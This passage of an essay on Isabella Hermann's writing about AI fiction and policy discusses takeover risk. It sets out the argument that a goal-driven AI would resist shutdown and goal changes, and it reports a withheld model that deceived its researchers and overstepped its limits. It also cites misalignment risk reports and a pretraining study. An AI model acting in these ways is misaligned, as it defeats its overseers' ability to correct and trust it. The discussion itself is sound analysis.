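Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who tested campaign messages, argue that talk of extinction has not produced sustained mobilization. If such talk absorbed the public's attention, campaigners who rely on it should be doing well. Concern about AI rises when messages are about jobs, relationships and mental health.

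Fiction can also distract from future risks. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) describes the risk that planning for safer AI will remind people of exciting stories, so they will take it less seriously than they should. Hermann's comparison of Bostrom's warning with Skynet could likewise lead a careless reader to take the warning too lightly.

### Machines without intentions

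Worrying about a takeover is only a distraction if a takeover isn't a serious danger. Hermann thinks it isn't, mainly because "machines do not have intentions". Her example is AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, which she says has no personal interests or feelings, let alone consciousness. That is true, but AlphaGo didn't need a wish to win in order to beat Lee.

Karl von Wendt, a German science fiction author who writes as Karl Olsberg, takes the danger literally. He has a doctorate on AI and has founded several AI-related companies. In the journal *TATuP* in 2024, Heil and von Wendt discussed his novel *Virtua*, in which an AI manipulates people and gets out of control. Von Wendt agrees with Hermann that a novel is meant to entertain, not to predict the future, and he put his view of the real problem in an afterword.

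His case rests on economics and decision theory. He says anyone who has had a house built knows how hard it is to get a contractor to do exactly what you want. The client may explain the job badly, the contractor may want to do as little as possible for the money, and defects may only show years later. He expects all of this to be worse with AI, which people understand much less well than they understand builders. Once an AI has a goal and can include itself in its plans, it will have reason to stop anyone from switching it off, because it can't reach the goal while it is off. For the same reason, it will resist changes to the goal and try to gain influence. It doesn't need to think like a person to do any of this, just as an aeroplane doesn't need to flap its wings to fly.

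Swoboda and colleagues set out the same reasoning in philosophical terms. People find it hard to specify what they want, as King Midas discovered when his food turned to gold. Whatever a system's final goal, certain *instrumental goals* will probably help it get there, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources. If its makers then try to correct a mistake in its goal, the system may resist, and if it is far more intelligent than they are, it may succeed. None of this requires the system to be conscious, resent people or want to rule.

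The reasoning assumes that the system plans far ahead and keeps its goal. Von Wendt says a conflict of interest then follows almost inevitably. That seems too strong, because engineers might build systems for short, limited tasks or train them to accept correction. He also said in 2024 that models such as GPT-4 did not yet make long-term plans and pursue them systematically. But to answer him, Hermann would have to show that machines can't pursue goals their makers didn't want, and her premise that they lack conscious intentions doesn't show that.

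By 2026 developers were finding related behaviour in their own models. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reported in September that OpenAI would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had done badly in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. It was more prone to deception than earlier models and more likely to overstep its limits to complete a task. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, adds that the model tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers.

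Hermann could fairly object that "lied" and "cheated" make software sound like a person, but OpenAI would have had the same problem under any other description. However, its staff noticed the behaviour and held the model back, so the bad test result was not a loss of control.

Formal risk assessments now cover the danger too. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, piloted an assessment of the risk that agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI would go rogue. As *making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026) explains, Anthropic's own risk report of August 2026 covers misalignment, meaning models that pursue unintended goals, alongside automated research and chemical and biological weapons. The agents in METR's pilot are not Skynet, but companies already use them, so an engineer who studies them is not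 neglecting the present.

### Stories as training data

Fiction may also affect AI in a way that Hermann's 2021 article doesn't discuss, because developers train language models on huge collections of text that include stories about AI. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch and added invented documents about AI, including science fiction passages and film plots, as about 1% of the training text. They then gave the models scenarios in which an AI could act well or badly. Documents about badly behaved AI raised the share of bad choices from 45% to 51%, but only on questions that the documents had covered. After the further training that developers use to make models helpful and safe, this model made fewer bad choices than the one trained without the added documents. Documents about well-behaved AI cut bad choices from 45% to 9%, and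 most of that improvement survived the further training. The experiment tested only small models on multiple-choice questions, and it can't isolate the influence of fiction because the invented documents also included news articles and research papers. If the effect is real, teaching audiences to read metaphorically won't remove it, because the models learn from the text directly.

### Who is responsible

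Hermann also wrote that AI systems "follow human interests". This is no longer always true of how they behave, since OpenAI had no interest in a model that deceived its researchers. But the people who make these systems still have to answer for them. OpenAI decided how to train GPT-6.1 Astra, how to test it and whether to sell it, and it remains responsible for those decisions however the model behaves. Von Wendt remarks that nobody can put an AI on trial or claim damages from it, which is a good reason to keep paying attention to its makers.

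Jackson credits OpenAI for holding the model back, but argues that a private company shouldn't decide whether its potentially dangerous product reaches the public. Hermann makes the same complaint about corporate power, and Jackson arrives at it by taking the danger seriously.

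## What does she want from AI policy and from stories about the future?

Hermann wants AI policy to keep people accountable for what machines do, and she wants stories in which people can still change the future. She developed the first aim with colleagues at the Berlin-Brandenburg Academy and the second mostly in her own writing on fiction.

### Who answers for the machine?

In November 2017 the council of the academy (BBAW) set up the group "Responsibility: Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence", which Hermann coordinated and the church historian Christoph Markschies chaired. Its members asked who is responsible when machines take over tasks that only people used to do. The academy's possible answers include whoever selected the data, whoever programmed the algorithm, or whoever failed to monitor the system well enough.

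The members met for three years and published their results in a series of booklets. They also interviewed representatives of seven companies, including Amazon, the insurer Allianz, Bosch and two firms that measure personality by analysing people's language. In the preface to the final volume, *Verantwortungsvoller Einsatz von KI?* (Ammon, Dössel and colleagues, 2021), Markschies, Hermann and Jens Krause write that the public often overestimates what AI can do and therefore imagines exaggerated threats. They got that impression from the interviews, but companies have reasons to make their products sound harmless, and what seven of them could do with AI before 2021 is a poor guide to what it can do now.

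At first the group discussed whether AI itself could be trustworthy or responsible. They came to see this as a dead end, because only a rational subject can take on responsibility. According to the philosopher Julian Nida-Rümelin, a member of the group, this means that a person can give reasons for an action, act on those reasons, and remain recognisably the same person from one situation to the next. In his introduction to *Vertrauenswürdige KI?* (Hermann, Kolliarakis and colleagues, 2020), Markschies compares AI to medicine. He writes that he trusts the pharmacist who developed a drug and the doctor who prescribed it, not the drug itself. He therefore objected to the phrase "trustworthy AI", which an expert group appointed by the European Commission had used in the title of its ethics guidelines.

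This argument rules out blaming the machine but leaves open which person to blame. If a hospital's software misses a tumour, the programmer, the hospital and the doctor are all rational subjects who could be blamed. The group's practical answer was competence, because people can only take responsibility for a system if they know enough to judge its output.

### The joint recommendations

The members decided not to write a joint final report. They all supported a short list of recommendations, dated April 2021, but signed the underlying chapters individually.

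They accept that AI can do many things better than people, so using it may be an ethical duty. But people are tempted to accept automated results without thinking, and often nobody can tell how a system reached them. Errors and discrimination then go unnoticed. People should therefore be able to put a system's predictions in context and, as far as possible, check them before anyone acts on them.

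For developers, this means working in mixed teams. Engineers need some training in ethics and ethicists need technical knowledge, because no general formula can determine whether a system is fair in a particular use. Systems should generate explanations of their own results as far as possible, and where they can't, legislators should regulate them sector by sector. Professional users should learn about the models and data behind the results. Everyone else should learn the basics at school, in vocational training or at university, and through public information campaigns. The group wanted the federal government, the states and education authorities to pay for this even though the pandemic had strained their budgets.

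Sabine Ammon, who wrote the chapter on ethics in development, warns that under the first of these proposals, an ethicist working inside a project may depend on it for money and serve only to make it look ethical. She suggests independent funding, external quality control and protection for ethicists who blow the whistle.

The words "as far as possible" matter a great deal here, because hospitals buy diagnostic software partly to find patterns that doctors miss, and the better the software gets at that, the less a doctor can check. Hermann had discussed this difficulty the year before in an essay with Günter Stock, the head of the Einstein Foundation Berlin.

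### Pilots, drivers and doctors

*Kompetent eigene Entscheidungen treffen?* (Hermann, Rostalski and Stock, 2020) consists of two essays. The legal scholar Frauke Rostalski wrote the first alone. She argues that software trained on someone's past choices captures only what that person once wanted, and she worries that people who follow its suggestions will stop developing.

Hermann and Stock wrote the second, about what they call the automation paradox. Engineers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, but expect the same people to step in when the machine fails. Hermann and Stock illustrate both parts of the paradox with aviation. In 2002 a collision warning system instructed one crew to climb and another to descend. An overworked air traffic controller told the first crew to descend as well, they obeyed him, and 71 people died. Better automation might have saved them. In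 October 2018, faulty data led software on a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX to push the nose down. The crew managed to switch the automation off, though Boeing hadn't told them about the software. The next morning another crew on the same aircraft failed to do so, and all 189 people on board died.

Pilots who rarely fly by hand get worse at it, and Hermann and Stock expect the same of drivers and surgeons. German traffic law, as amended in 2017, makes this worse. It lets drivers of highly automated cars turn their attention away from the road, but they must be ready to take over at once and are still liable for damage they cause through negligence. Hermann and Stock call such a driver a "moral crumple zone", the researcher Madeleine Elish's term for a person who takes the blame and so protects the technology's reputation.

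They propose regular practice without the machine, lessons on automated driving for learner drivers, and more statistics in medical training. They want designers to plan for the user from the start instead of treating people as a source of disturbance. They also want more research on explaining what AI systems have learned. One example is an image recognition system that seemed to recognise horses but was relying on a copyright notice on the horse pictures.

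They are less sure about liability. They say programmers could carry more of it, but admit that this may simply shift the blame to someone else. They also discuss making the machine a legal person, so that victims would know whom to sue, and report the objection that treating robots like humans would dehumanise humans. They leave it to society to find a better arrangement.

This is the best of Hermann's policy texts because it shows the limits of training, the group's answer. Training helps a pilot who has time to react and knows what the software does, but it doesn't help one whose manufacturer has kept the software secret, or make it fair to blame him. In the 2021 volume, Hermann and Stock repeated their proposals for training but left out the crumple zone, while other members of the group dealt with liability.

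### Governing before the damage is done

Hermann's broadest policy text came out of a September 2019 workshop that the academy group held with the German Council on Foreign Relations. Researchers, ministry officials, standards bodies and technology companies took part. Hermann wrote up the results with Georgios Kolliarakis, a research adviser at the Council. The proposals therefore come partly from the participants and can't all be treated as her own views.

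Their subject was "anticipatory governance". They use "governance" to mean everything that can steer a technology, including codes of conduct, research funding and technical standards as well as laws. It is anticipatory because several futures are possible, and which one comes about depends on what people decide now. Officials should therefore study likely effects early and, ideally, develop shared visions of the future they want.

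Hermann and Kolliarakis recommend regulating uses of AI rather than the technology itself, and checking whether existing law already covers a problem before passing a new one. For sensitive uses such as face and emotion recognition, they consider a moratorium possible until there are ways to manage the risk. They criticise the strong presence of industry in the Commission's expert group and want more ethicists and civil society organisations involved. They also want Europe to invest more boldly, build "champions" that can compete with American and Chinese companies, and sell "European branded AI" on the strength of its standards.

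Hermann and Kolliarakis say that European values and competitiveness needn't conflict. Their own report gives reasons to doubt this, since some companies were moving to China or the United States to develop AI and then selling it in the EU. Participants also disagreed about whether particular uses needed their own laws. They complain that existing AI strategies pursue several competing aims, but their own list has the same fault, because they don't say which aim should take priority when two conflict.

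The EU has since legislated on several of these points. The AI Act of 2024 regulates uses of AI according to risk. It bans some uses, including most emotion recognition at work and in schools, and requires human oversight of high-risk systems, although in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules. The Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025, but a revised directive makes manufacturers liable for defective software in products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

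### Neither utopia nor dystopia

Hermann had already asked for "a positive narrative for the future" in her 2018 essay for HIIG. Her narrative consisted of programmers who understand the social context of their data, an informed public, and "bold policy and smart regulation" to protect democratic values and minorities. She called the German government's AI strategy a promising start, but thought the country could spend a lot more.

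Hermann turned to the stories themselves in her second book, *Zukunft ohne Angst* ("Future without fear", 2025), which starts from the popularity of dystopia. German newspapers used the adjective "dystopisch" once in 1998 and more than 700 times in 2023. Journalists now apply it to the real world, as if the bad future had already arrived, and Hermann sees a danger that this will lead to resignation.

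She doesn't claim that dystopias always paralyse people. Women in many countries have worn the robes of *The Handmaid's Tale* to protest against restrictions on abortion. In a British survey, people who had just seen the climate disaster film *The Day After Tomorrow* were more worried about climate change and more willing to act, at least for a while. But she also cites research in which frightening environmental messages made people defensive and passive, and critics who think audiences come away relieved that their own world isn't so bad yet. The evidence is mixed, and the newspaper counts show only that a word has become fashionable.

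Hermann distrusts utopias as well as dystopias, though many people who are tired of dystopias, among them the novelist Theresa Hannig, call for utopias instead. She argues that an elite usually decides what the perfect society looks like and may impose it without regard for individuals, and that people who can't or won't take part have no place in it. National Socialism, Soviet communism and Maoism all promised a better future to parts of their societies and killed millions. She adds that *Brave New World* and *1984* describe societies that are utopias for their rulers and dystopias only for the people who resist.

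Her alternative is anti-dystopia, the idea behind her 2021 congress. In *Das Konzept der Anti-Dystopie als Narrativ für die Zukunft*, a short summary of a talk, she describes its future as "not necessarily bad". An anti-dystopian story begins in a catastrophe that grew out of present-day problems. It differs from a dystopia because decline isn't inevitable, and from a utopia because society doesn't become perfect.

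Her main example is Kim Stanley Robinson's novel *The Ministry for the Future* (2020). It opens with a heatwave that kills millions of people in India. An international agency in Zurich then spends decades trying to protect future generations, partly by persuading central banks to pay for carbon left in the ground, while militants use violence for the same cause. Things improve, but slowly, and many people are killed in the process.

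The political scientist Arne Sönnichsen (2026) thinks this is where Hermann is strongest, in his review of the book for the *Zeitschrift für Fantastikforschung*, a German journal of research on fantastic fiction. She treats such novels as implicit theories of how societies change, with setbacks and conflicts over values, and she writes for readers outside universities. But he can't tell whether anti-dystopia is a genre, a type of story or a way of reading, or how it relates to "hopepunk" and "solarpunk", two labels for hopeful fiction. He also finds little on how the hope readers take from a novel could affect parliaments, public consultations or other institutions.

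His second objection is more serious. A reader can enjoy Robinson's novel without knowing its genre, but a book that promises people the power to act should say more about how they would use it.

### A day in the life of Kai

In May 2026 Hermann had a chance to try out hopeful storytelling about AI at a workshop on AI in 2036. SCRIPTS, a Berlin research cluster that studies liberal societies and their critics, invited 17 people to the Hertie School, including a doctoral researcher, a company's head of AI and a retired IT specialist. One group wrote a dystopian scenario, another a utopian one and the third an ambivalent one. According to SCRIPTS's *No miracles, no aliens!* (2026), the scenarios had to be plausible and concrete.

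Hermann, of all people, had to coach the utopians. As Hermann (2026), in *On the Possibility of Imagining Utopias*, recalls, she had seen earlier workshops produce flying cars and household robots, or assume that well-informed people automatically make the right decisions. Her group of five first discussed which uses of AI they would like to see. They chose:

- fair and efficient health care with the support of AI
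- AI in schools that leaves teachers more room for discussion
- digital assistants that help citizens deal with public offices
- open-source software and digital sovereignty, meaning control over one's own technology
- a ban on business models whose algorithms encourage social division.

SCRIPTS reports that the group also had to imagine political changes before they could sketch anything positive: breaking up monopolies, socialising the profits of technology companies and introducing a basic income.

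The group then drew a day in the life of a teenager called Kai on a flipchart. Kai has close relationships, takes part in civic life and feels able to change things, while AI stays mostly in the background. AI is a learning "buddy", and teachers focus on ethics, debate and mental health. A skate park is built in record time because technology has removed the bureaucracy.

One participant told Hermann that he had never thought so positively about the future, and that people can realise whatever they can imagine. She was impressed that such different people had needed only an hour of a three-hour workshop to create a vision that could guide them at work and in volunteering. She concludes that change may begin this way.

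The exercise shows little more than that five people can agree on an attractive future in an hour, and that at least one of them went home more hopeful. The organisers had assigned the group a utopia, so its optimism was part of the task. The participants had chosen to spend a Friday afternoon on the future of AI, and the accounts come from the coach and the organisers. Nobody reports asking the participants later whether they had done anything differently. Hermann's own chapter on failed utopias also shows that the hopeful man's conclusion is wrong as it stands.

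Kai's world would have trouble passing the tests in that chapter. Hermann asks whom each utopia excludes, and this one might exclude the skate park's neighbours, because faster planning procedures give people less time to object. A ban on algorithms that encourage division would be hard to draft, however sensible it sounds, because the law would have to distinguish division from fierce political argument.

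Still, the group changed who owned the technology companies and who received the profits before they let AI improve anyone's life. At a discussion the following evening, the political scientist Genia Kostka similarly argued that AI reinforces whatever political system it is part of. The order of the group's changes and Kostka's argument both fit Hermann's long-standing view that the important decisions about AI are political.

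Visions like Kai's can help people decide what they want from a policy. If they want teachers to have more time for debate, a ministry can check whether any new software gives them that time. But the vision can't show that software is the best way to provide it, because the group began by asking which uses of AI they wanted. Hiring more teachers might work better. Comparing the costs and likely effects is a job for technology assessment.

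The ambivalent group's scenario came closer to presenting a real choice. In it, pupils at one school learn with a state-run AI, while richer parents elsewhere pay for better models. People could still improve this flawed future, so it is more anti-dystopian than Kai's. It also leaves a government to decide how much to spend on the public system and whether to limit what parents can buy. Hermann's group could have got further with the same method by sending Kai through the day twice, once at each school.
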